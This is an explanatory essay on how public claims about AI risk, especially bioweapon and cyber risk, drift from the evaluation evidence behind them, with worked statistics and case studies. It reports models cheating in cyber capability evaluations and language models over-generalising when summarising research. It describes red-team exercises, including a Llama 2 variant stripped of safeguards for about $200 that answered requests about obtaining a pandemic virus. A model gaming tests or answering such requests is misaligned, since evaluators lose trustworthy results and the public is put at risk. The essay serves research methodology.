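# How faithfully public claims about AI risk match the evaluation evidence

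## From a test result to a public claim

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make public claims about its risks, as do officials, campaigners and journalists. Many of these claims are about the danger that AI will help someone carry out a biological attack, break into computer systems or sway the opinions of large numbers of people. Most of them rest on an evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do or what people can do with its help. The models are mainly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code and increasingly carry out long tasks alone.

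Companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Few people outside the field read the evaluations. Most read an article about one or hear a minister mention it, and by then the wording may have changed several times. A claim is faithful if it matches what the cited evidence supports. It is an overstatement if it claims more risk, or more certainty of risk, than that evidence supports, and an understatement if it claims less risk, or more certainty of safety.

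### The kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and usually automated, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out, so they're good for comparing models. Inferring an ability from a score takes a further argument, which often nobody has made. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only about half came with any evidence that they measure what their makers say they measure. Researchers nonetheless mostly report scores as if they were capabilities, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes.

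In a red-team exercise, an expert converses with the model and tries to get it to produce something harmful. Success shows that the model can produce this output, but not whether anyone could act on it or could have found the same material in an afternoon with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports for rarely including a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary tools.

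And if the testers find nothing? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some rate *p* or at half that rate, and 520 independent test prompts produce no harmful answer at all. The clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the worse rate by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^520

If *p* is 1 in 100, this comes to about 0.07, so someone who began at even odds should now put only a 7% chance on the worse rate. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. At 1 in 100,000 it hardly moves from 50%. So the same clean sheet is strong evidence about common harms and close to worthless about very rare ones. (Kaur doesn't assert that any particular weapons risk is that rare. The true rates are largely unmeasured.)

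In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to work with a model or without it, usually with internet access only, and compare how the two groups perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in a laboratory. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute the difference between the groups in a well-run trial to the model, which they cannot do with a benchmark or red-team exercise.

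The result of a human uplift trial applies only to the people, task and model version tested. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials or were running them, and who described many problems. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. Developers update models partway through a study. Members of the comparison group can secretly use a chatbot. A trial also tests only one of many routes to the harmful goal, and one interviewee warned that finding no effect there doesn't "rule out all the other pathways that you didn't study". Sample sizes in the trials they discussed ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

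Trial results also vary with the type of task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on biological tasks done at a computer, but it describes the evidence from physical laboratories as mixed. A public claim that cites a trial of AI and biology without saying which type of task it tested leaves out most of the finding.

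To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers can build a network and have the model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has a simulation called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model that completes it has shown that it can carry out a long attack on that network. But the network may not resemble a real target, and a researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that this was one of the team's big worries. Models may also cheat. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass doesn't always mean that the model used the skill under test.

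Unlike the evidence above, incident reports describe real attacks. According to a February 2026 summary by Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the international report described criminal groups and state-associated attackers as actively using AI, especially to scale up the preparatory stages of an attack. But incident reports have no comparison group, so they can show that attackers used a model but rarely how far they would have got without one. They also omit attacks that nobody noticed.

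Evidence on persuasion comes mostly from survey experiments. Researchers show some participants an AI-written message, or let them talk with a chatbot, and then compare their average stated opinions, usually soon afterwards, with those of people who saw something neutral. These experiments don't measure changes in votes or show whether anyone outside the study would have read the message to the end. Some of the shift in opinion may not be persuasion, because participants may guess the hypothesis and adjust their behaviour, or give answers that make them look good. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both among the threats to such studies.

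### Five terms and one invented trial

Suppose 200 students attempt a planning exercise. Of the 100 with only internet access, 20 succeed. Of the 100 who also have an AI model, 30 succeed.

Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it, here ten percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* found that organisations use the term in contradictory ways, and that OpenAI sometimes uses it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

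The risk ratio is the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. For rates of 30% and 20%, it is 1.5. The ratio does not show the starting rate. For example, an increase from one success in a million to two in a million gives a ratio of 2.

The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For the invented trial, the 95% interval around 1.5 runs from 0.92 to 2.46, so the model might make people slightly worse at the exercise or more than double their success.

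A null result is one in which researchers find no statistically significant difference. The invented trial has a null result because its interval includes 1, the value for no effect, even though 50% more people succeeded with the model than without it. The trial included too few people to show whether the model is useless or rather helpful. Intervals in real trials can be even wider. Hong and colleagues measured a risk ratio of 0.79 on their main outcome, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

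Elicitation is the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model might solve 30 of 100 tasks with one attempt at each, and 55 with a command line and ten attempts at each. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

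*More compute, more capability*, a set of experiments by the UK AI Security Institute on how long testers let a model work, shows how much this matters in practice. The institute estimated the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best current models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million. A score that is still rising when testers stop is a lower bound on what the model can do.

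### From the experiment to the speech

A result usually passes through several hands before the public meets it. Here is one way the invented trial could travel.

| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Among 200 students using Model X for two hours, 30% succeeded with the model and 20% without (risk ratio 1.5, 95% interval 0.92 to 2.46) | Abandoned pilots, sensitive details of the task |
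| Abstract | We found no significant difference in success (30% against 20%) | The interval |
| Announcement | Trial finds no significant uplift from Model X | The success rates |
| Headline | AI no help to would-be attackers, study finds | "Significant", and the model's name |
| Policy document | Research indicates that AI does not raise this risk | The task, the participants and the date |
| Speech | We have tested these systems and they are safe | The source |

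Each missing limit is a lost caveat, meaning a limit stated in the study that a later account omits. The same trial could just as easily have led to a claim in the other direction. "AI makes attackers 50% more successful" uses the same figures of 30 and 20 and omits the same interval.

Laboratories report many of their tests in a system card, the document they publish alongside a new model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that these documents frequently omit basic details of method. Some omissions have a good reason, since a full description of a weapons test might help someone misuse the model, but they still prevent readers from judging the result. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said it was often very difficult to tell from these documents what a study had done, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

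Abstracts omit detail for lack of room. The one by Hong and colleagues gives the success rates and the P value for the main outcome, but the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 appears only in the body of the paper. In an announcement, by contrast, the writers choose what to include. In July 2024, Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* criticized OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on a well-known benchmark, using a prompt that makes the model reason step by step, and compared it with rival scores obtained without that prompt. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned the prompt but didn't say that the rivals were tested without it.

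Even a careful announcement can omit a detail that matters later. When the UK government presented the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it wrote that the duration of "some cyber tasks" AI can complete was "roughly doubling every eight months". The sentence includes the hedges "some" and "roughly" but not the token budget. The institute has since estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months on a small budget, with a trend about 60% steeper on a large one. A speechwriter who quotes the eight-month figure today will understate the pace, even though the source is official.

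Headlines and news summaries tend to drop qualifiers. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that tests with a fixed budget "can systematically underestimate" what AI agents are capable of, and noted that extra computing made no difference on one health benchmark. The news site The Decoder wrote in its summary that fixed budgets "systematically underestimate" agents' capabilities, omitting the "can" that allowed for such exceptions.

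A policy document that reports a result may cite the news article or another policy document. When each document cites the one before, they form a citation chain, and some chains lead back to no original evidence. Speeches have no footnotes, so listeners have no source to check. The time frame is often stretched as well. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people read trial results as statements about future or long-term risk, when the trial had measured one moment under particular conditions.

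### Faithful, sound, true

A claim is faithful if it matches its source, which anyone with both texts can check. Judging whether the source is sound requires knowing whether the experiment measured the right outcome, whether the model caused the difference, how far the finding extends beyond the participants, and how precise it is. An experiment can do well on some of these and poorly on others. For example, it may establish a real effect on a badly chosen measure, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". Whether the claim is true depends on how the world is, and neither the claim nor the study settles that.

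Suppose a newspaper cites the invented trial and writes that the model doubles an attacker's chance of success. The claim is unfaithful because the trial found a ratio of 1.5 and couldn't rule out no effect. Two years later, a far larger trial of the same model finds a ratio of 2. The newspaper's claim was correct, but it was still unfaithful because the evidence it cited didn't support it.

In another invented trial, the graders knew which plans came from people with the model and marked those plans generously. The paper reports a doubling with a narrow interval, and a minister repeats the finding exactly, including its limits. Someone then has the plans regraded blind and the difference disappears, so the minister's claim was false even though it matched the paper.

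Chan describes a 2024 case in which the evidence for a claim was weak but the claim seemed right anyway. Anthropic presented its model Claude 3 Opus as ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, using scores that OpenAI had published a year earlier. A newer version of GPT-4 beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan, who had used all these models, still thought Opus was probably slightly better.

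Public claims both overstate and understate AI risk, and the two errors harm different people. If officials believe an overstatement about cyberattacks, they may restrict tools that defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. Campaigners who overstate the risk also make people less likely to trust a later, better-founded warning. Understating the risk mainly harms the people an attack would hurt, who had no say in the model's release. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend that researchers recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry them. They suggest a fivefold uplift as an example of such an effect.

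## How to check a claim against its source

A reader who has only a claim can find its source by following its citation to the next document, then that document's citation, and so on to the last document that contains data. The people who ran the test usually wrote that document. A news article about a study is not the source, and neither is a review that mentions the study in passing. If the citations end before any data appear, the reader has nothing to compare the claim with.

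Then compare the claim and the source on seven points:

1. Model and settings: which AI system did the researchers test, and with what prompts, tools and effort?
2. People tested: who used it? Novices, professionals, the researchers themselves?
3. Comparison group: how well did people or systems do without it?
4. Task measured: what exactly counted as success?
5. Size of effect: how large was the difference, and is the figure a count, a percentage or a ratio?
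6. Uncertainty: what range of values fits the data, and how often would the measurement be wrong?
7. Date: when did the researchers run the test, as opposed to when they published it or when someone cited it?

Few claims have room for all seven, and a headline has room for two or three at most. An omission matters if a reader who knew the missing fact would come to a different conclusion. Sometimes the source lacks the information. If a study had no comparison group, for example, its result can't support a claim about uplift, however carefully the claim is worded.

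### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The claim that AI designed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours is a good one to practise on because it has circulated for more than four years and its source is only three pages long. Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the small drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, published that source with three co-authors in 2022 as a comment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by co-author Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces the comment's opening page and lists more than a dozen news outlets that covered the work.

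The model was MegaSyn, a commercial program that generates structures for possible drugs. It isn't a chatbot or other language model. It normally penalises candidate molecules for predicted toxicity. For a 2021 Swiss conference on science that might affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties, the team made it reward predicted toxicity instead and steered it towards compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not give it VX's exact structure, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

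Only the company's own scientists took part, so the result doesn't show what an amateur could do with the same software. The team also didn't count, for comparison, how many plausible candidates a chemist could have found by older methods. The chemist Jeffrey Kovac told Chemistry World that good chemists "have been designing new molecules for a long time". He also doubted that compounds more toxic than existing chemical weapons would make any qualitative difference.

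The claim and the source differ most on the task. The team generated all 40,000 molecules on a computer. It made and tested none of them for the study, and did not check whether anyone could make them. "Toxic" meant that the company's predictive models scored a molecule within a threshold that the team chose and didn't publish. One of those models predicts the dose that would kill half of a group of test animals.

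The 40,000 figure is a count of predictions. A looser threshold or a longer run would have increased it without making anything more dangerous. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" says that many of the molecules were predicted to be more toxic than VX, but gives no figure for "many" in the text. The six hours are running time on a server and exclude the work of building the models, which the company had already done for other purposes.

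Urbina and his colleagues published no error rate for the predictions. He told Chemistry World that there would obviously be "a number of false positives", and called it "definitely a real possibility" that something in the set was more potent than VX. If one prediction in a hundred were right, the set would contain 400 molecules as toxic as the models predicted, and if half were right it would contain 20,000. The toxicity model was trained mainly on pesticides, environmental toxins and drugs, while the new molecules were, by the team's own account, in an entirely separate region of chemical space. Predictive models tend to be least reliable when they extrapolate like this. But the program also produced VX and several other known chemical weapons, although its training data contained none of them, so some of the predictions were certainly right. Outsiders can't work out how many because,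 as Ekins explained in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, the company will never share the molecules. That's surely the right decision, but it means the sixth point can't be filled in.

The experiment shows what one program could do in 2021, but not what newer systems can do. Someone who cites it in 2026 as a measure of current AI could understate the danger as easily as overstate it.

A faithful version might read: "In 2021, scientists at a drug company reversed the scoring in their own software. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 virtual molecules that their models rated as toxic. The scientists did not make or test any of them."

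Some readers thought even this deserved little alarm. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that the reversal was easy and added that practically everyone in the field already knew it. But a toxicity score doesn't show whether a compound is feasible to produce or meets the practical requirements of a weapon, and attackers who want a nerve agent don't need a new one. Von Csefalvay concluded that virtually all of the molecules were very likely useless in practice. Urbina and his co-authors, by contrast, thought that getting from a design to a physical compound needn't be a very big step. They disagree mostly about whether a shortage of designs ever held attackers back, which the experiment doesn't address. Von Csefalvay's conclusion may well be right, but it rests on general knowledge of the field, since nobody has published tests of these molecules.

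### What survived the retelling

In March 2022, Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* kept the most important limit by saying that the molecules had scored within the company's "desired threshold" of toxicity. HotHardware's headline, *Researchers Claim An AI Developed 40K Lethal Chemical Weapons*, dropped this limit and presented predictions as weapons that an AI had "developed". The article itself was more careful, calling the molecules "potentially lethal" and quoting the authors' sentence that included the word "predicted". *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an article about the conference series, also kept "predicted".

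Other changes are smaller. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident database with an entry called *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022). The entry's summary, labelled "AI generated", gives the number of compounds as "over 40,000", while the original gives 40,000. *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also gives "over 40,000" and adds that "assuredly more than a few" would be at least as toxic as VX, whereas Urbina had called that a real possibility.

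In September 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article by Jessica Hamzelou under the title "The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech". The English title doesn't include the figure. The magazine's Japanese edition put it in the headline of *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons"), which continues with the shock of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Neither this headline nor the summary beneath it includes "predicted" or mentions that the team made nothing. The summary also turns a single experiment into a standing ability, something that a drug-discovery AI can do if run in reverse. The same sentence then moves on to people who asked Anthropic's models how to make dangerous pathogens. A reader could easily take the two for the same kind of AI, and could take VX, a chemical weapon, for a biological one. (The summary does add that many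 scientists think current safeguards are sufficient.)

Not all of this is the journalists' fault. The original comment describes the work on its first page as a proof of concept for "making biochemical weapons", and the line under its title ends with the words "a computational proof". King's College London, where one of the authors works, announced the paper under the title *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*. The "could" is a fair hedge, but "create" overstates the result, which was a list of structures on a server.

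### Where exaggeration enters

Research on health news suggests that this pattern is common and that much of the exaggeration is there before a journalist gets involved. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of statement that went further than the journal article.

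| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals, cells or simulations applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggeration didn't seem to attract much more news coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, against 52% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their baseline without judging whether it was exaggerated, so they probably missed some exaggeration. They also pointed out that their study was correlational. Perhaps some research is tempting to overstate, and press officers and journalists do so independently.

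To test this, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, received 312 press releases from nine British press offices before publication. They randomly assigned each release to get suggested rewording to match the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or only a harmless change of synonym. Then they examined 2,257 news stories.

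Randomly assigning press releases to receive suggested rewording had little effect. With the suggestions, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% without. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a null result. But press offices could refuse the suggestions, and many had become more careful before the trial began, so the releases in the different groups were similar. When Adams and colleagues instead sorted the releases by what they contained, the gap in headlines grew to 60% against 32%. That comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the releases could explain part of the gap.

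The evidence on caveats is harder to dismiss. When a press release included a caveat about cause and effect, 20% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with fewer than 1% when the release had none. The added caution didn't visibly reduce coverage, since 55% of releases made the news with or without the suggested rewording.

Press offices may also respond to scrutiny. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer overstated causal claims after the 2014 study, though they couldn't show that the study was the reason. All of this research is about health, and the percentages may not apply to AI, because an AI laboratory announcing its own product has different incentives from a university announcing a paper about diet. But someone who finds an overstated claim in AI news should probably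 still read the announcement before blaming the reporter.

### Summaries written by machines

Language models now write some of the summaries that come between a source and a public claim, as in the OECD entry. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how faithful such summaries are. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and looked for three ways a summary can be broader than the original. A model can drop the numbers and the group studied, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general. It can change a finding from the past tense to the present, as the Japanese summary of the molecule experiment does. It can also turn a finding into a recommendation.

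Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries by six of the ten models made broad statements significantly more often than the original articles did. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a statement, compared with 89 of the summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B and 65 of those by ChatGPT-4o. When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, most made broad statements more often. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Summaries by human experts for a medical journal's digest service did not differ significantly from the original articles.

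This study is also worth checking on the seven points. Peters and Chin-Yee wrote in their abstract that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalisations. The figure behind this, 4.85, is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio can be far larger than the ratio of the probabilities. For instance, they put LLaMA 3.3 70B at 39 times the originals, but 89 of its summaries contained broad generalisations compared with 20 of the original abstracts, which is about four and a half times as many.

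They also wrote that they had not observed the tendency in Claude models. Yet 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries made broad statements, twice as many as the originals did. The difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.064), but this null result is a rather weak reason to trust the model. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates do not describe the models people use at the end of 2026, which could be better or worse.

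None of this undermines the main finding, since a rise from 20 to 89 is large however one expresses it. But a chatbot's summary of the source may introduce further errors, so anyone checking a claim should read at least the methods and the main result directly.

### What chosen cases can show

Sumner and colleagues could report that 40% of press releases exaggerated advice because they defined their collection first and then coded everything in it, including the careful releases. The story of the 40,000 molecules can't support a figure like that, because people look up a claim's source when the claim already seems suspicious or has become famous, and they rarely write about claims that turn out to be accurate. Cases found this way can show that a kind of error happens and how, but not what share of public claims about AI risk are unfaithful or whether overstatements outnumber understatements.

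Selection of this kind misled ape-language research in the 1970s. Several researchers believed they had taught apes to use human language, and noted down the most impressive things the animals signed. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. As Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lessons from a Chimp*, the full record showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and the ape-language project collapsed. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

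To count unfaithful claims about AI risk properly, researchers would likewise have to choose the speakers, outlets and dates in advance, draw claims at random, and have two people independently score each one on the seven points. Sumner and colleagues double-coded about a quarter of their press releases, and their coders agreed 91% of the time, so the method is workable. It is also slow, because each press release, with its article and news stories, took three to four hours. A 2023 audit of one policy paper's citations and another audit of academic papers are a start, but neither randomly sampled what companies, officials and newspapers tell the public.

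## Demonstrations without a comparison group

Much of the public evidence on AI and biological weapons consists of demonstrations in which someone asks a chatbot for help with an attack and an expert confirms that the answer looks dangerous. Like most red-team exercises, these demonstrations usually have no comparison group, so even a correct and alarming answer doesn't show how much the chatbot added to the risk.

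Suppose that 90% of attackers with a chatbot find a workable plan, and that 1 in 1,000 of those with a plan can carry it out. Their chance of a successful attack is then 9 in 10,000. If 80% would have found a plan with a search engine anyway, the chatbot raised the chance from 8 in 10,000. If only 9% would have found one, the chatbot raised it tenfold, from 0.9 in 10,000. The chatbot's answers could be word for word the same in both cases, so researchers need a comparison group to tell the cases apart. To find the absolute size of the added risk, they also need to know the chance that an attacker with a plan can carry it out, which depends on materials, equipment and practical skill.

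A demonstration shows that the model's safeguards let the text through. If a specialist has checked the answer, it also shows whether the answer is accurate. But a specialist who runs the conversation can ask the right follow-up questions and ignore the mistakes, which a novice often can't do.

### Two references and one classroom

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, September 2023) argued that some powerful models likely to appear soon might be too risky to release openly. Releasing a model openly here means publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The paper named biological weapons among the main dangers. It said that language models may "reduce the human expertise required" for dangerous biological research, and cited two works in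 support.

One was *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an essay in which J. B. Sandbrink reasoned that language models could make existing knowledge more accessible and "thus may lower the barriers to biological misuse". The essay reported no experiment. It cited the second work, so both references lead to the same piece of evidence.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, to help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and answered questions about how to obtain them. Each group then reported what it had found, and Soice and colleagues based their paper on these reports.

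Every group used a chatbot, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise can't cleanly separate the chatbots' contribution from the web's. Nobody had time to work through a laboratory protocol, even on a screen. Soice and colleagues acknowledged these limits in the methods section and called the work a classroom exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic.

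The abstract makes a much bolder claim, that the results suggest language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". A one-hour exercise with about ten people can't support such a confident prediction. The caveat was lost within the paper itself, before any journalist or policy researcher had read it.

By comparison, Seger and colleagues' "may" is careful. But readers who see two references for a sentence about expertise will probably assume that somebody measured expertise. Seger and colleagues cited the same two works again in their recommendations, where they gave models that can "materially assist" the development of biological weapons as an example of what developers might have to withhold.

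They did quote one source that made the right comparison. In July 2023 Anthropic had written that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's misuse of biology "relative to solely having internet access". Anthropic called the effect "likely small today" and expected it to grow within two or three years. It based this on extensive testing by biosecurity experts but didn't publish the data, so outsiders couldn't check the size of the effect or how it was measured.

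### A comparison that answered another question

A month after the policy paper, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, two of the researchers behind the classroom exercise, published a larger exercise with a mostly new team. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 participants, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus while making their pretended bad intentions obvious. The team chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its relatives, so it would be unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

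Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Other developers had spent about $200 retraining the "Spicy" version to ignore them, and Gopal and colleagues had trained it further on virology papers. Base almost always refused openly malicious requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer them. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful.

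This experiment usefully compared a released model with a version stripped of its safeguards. It shows that somebody can remove the safeguards for the price of a cheap phone, and that the stripped model then answers questions the original refuses. It doesn't show how much either version helps people beyond what they could find online. Measuring that would have required some participants to try the same task with only a search engine.

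None of the participants obtained enough information to get the virus, though one came very close. The researchers wrote that they themselves could reach a complete answer in about half an hour, and that any user able to recognise and ignore the model's errors could do the same. But they had already mapped the possible routes from published sources to make their marking scheme, so they knew what a right answer looked like.

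The failures aren't very reassuring either. If every participant had an independent 16% chance of success, 17 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Sceptics who cite this study as proof that Llama 2 was useless to attackers are reading too much into it, as are readers who find it alarming.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents". This is an extrapolation. They tested one generation of model at one time, so they did not measure a trend. They relied on the general record of AI models improving, which was sensible, but that evidence did not come from their hackathon.

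They also anticipated the objection that all of this is online anyway. They wrote that they were not claiming models provide information that is "otherwise unattainable". They argued that people use chatbots for things they could look up because chatbots explain, summarise and save time, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This is a good reason to expect some uplift, and also a reason to include a comparison group, since researchers can measure ease by timing people with and without the model.

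### The audit and the replies

In late 2023 a pseudonymous writer published an audit of the policy paper, having followed all the references about biological risk they could find. The writer looked for evidence on whether a model provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of such information is what stops them from making a weapon. None of the references provided good evidence on either point. The best was Anthropic's statement, whose data were unpublished. The writer also examined the hackathon paper, which wasn't part of the original audit, and found no good evidence there either.

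One author of the hackathon paper, who was not speaking for the whole team, largely accepted the criticism of the method. The team had discussed adding a group with only a search engine and had decided against it. The author agreed that, without such a group, the study did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. But the author stood by the argument about future models, because a model can act as a cheap expert tutor as well as supply facts. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have practically no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years. If they wouldn't, the author argued, they needed a reason why weapons research should be different.

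This challenge is fair, and it gives the argument a stronger basis. But it supports a forecast, and an experiment that couldn't have tested that forecast adds no support for it.

Other readers thought the audit overstated its case. The auditor had presented the policy paper as a call to ban powerful open models based on these references. But Seger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky". They asked developers to assess the risks and be willing to withhold a model if the risks outweighed the benefits. Gopal and colleagues didn't propose a ban either. They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for catastrophes and to carry insurance, although the auditor thought this would amount to a ban in practice.

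The auditor conceded that the difference between current and future models deserved more attention, but replied that Seger and colleagues moved between the two, making claims about the future and recommendations for the present. The reply has some merit. In the same footnote, they said they made no predictions about how risky the next generation of models would be, but earlier in the paper they had called it "prudent to assume" that those models could be capable enough to bring about specific extreme risks. The two statements can be reconciled, since a precaution isn't a forecast, but few readers will use the footnote to do so.

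The auditor also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research, and suggested that the foundation may have been paying for a conclusion it already held. Several commenters rejected this. One said the foundation had also funded research that found the opposite about AI's importance to biological risk. Another agreed that little could be learned from the existing experiments, but doubted that "groundless" chains of references were typical of the field. A third, an employee of the organisation behind both MIT exercises, accepted the criticism of the experiments but added that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. The auditor replied that anyone who wants laws based on secret evidence must be especially careful with the evidence they do make public.

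Despite the tone of the debate, nearly everyone on both sides agreed that the published experiments did not show that current models added to the risk. They disagreed about whether the policy paper had implied otherwise, and about how much weight to give a forecast.

### How references become authority

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the Harvard neurologist Steven Greenberg worked out how a medical claim can gain authority without gaining evidence. He studied the belief that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected 242 papers that discussed the belief and 675 citations between them. By 2007, these citations formed 220,553 chains supporting the belief and 28 supporting the critical view. Greenberg named the ways the belief had gained authority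 through citation.

| Greenberg's term | What authors do | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Cite the data that support a claim and ignore the data that don't | Of 214 citations to experimental papers, 94% went to four supportive papers and 6% to six critical ones |
| Amplification | Support a claim by citing papers that have no data on it | 95% of all citation chains ran through four reviews by one research group |
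| Citation diversion | Cite real data but change its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a little in the other two |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper that says nothing about the claim | 9 of 37 citations for a claim about the order in which damage occurs |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | A suggestion that deposits "may represent early changes" became a statement that they come first |
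| Back door | Cite brief abstracts as if they were full papers | Seven papers did this, using 12 abstracts |

The biology references of 2023 form a much smaller network, and only some of these terms fit it. Amplification fits, because Sandbrink's essay added a second reference but no second experiment. Anthropic's statement resembles the back door, since a conclusion entered the policy literature without its methods or data. Transmutation did not occur in the policy paper, which kept the crucial word "may".

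Citation bias is harder to judge because researchers had so few experiments of any kind to ignore in September 2023, although the auditor did complain that they were neglecting a paper which argued that making a weapon is a far bigger obstacle than knowing how. The researchers also did not simply cite one another in a circle. Gopal and colleagues cited the policy paper for the point that nobody can stop third parties from removing a released model's safeguards, and their own experiment supports that point.

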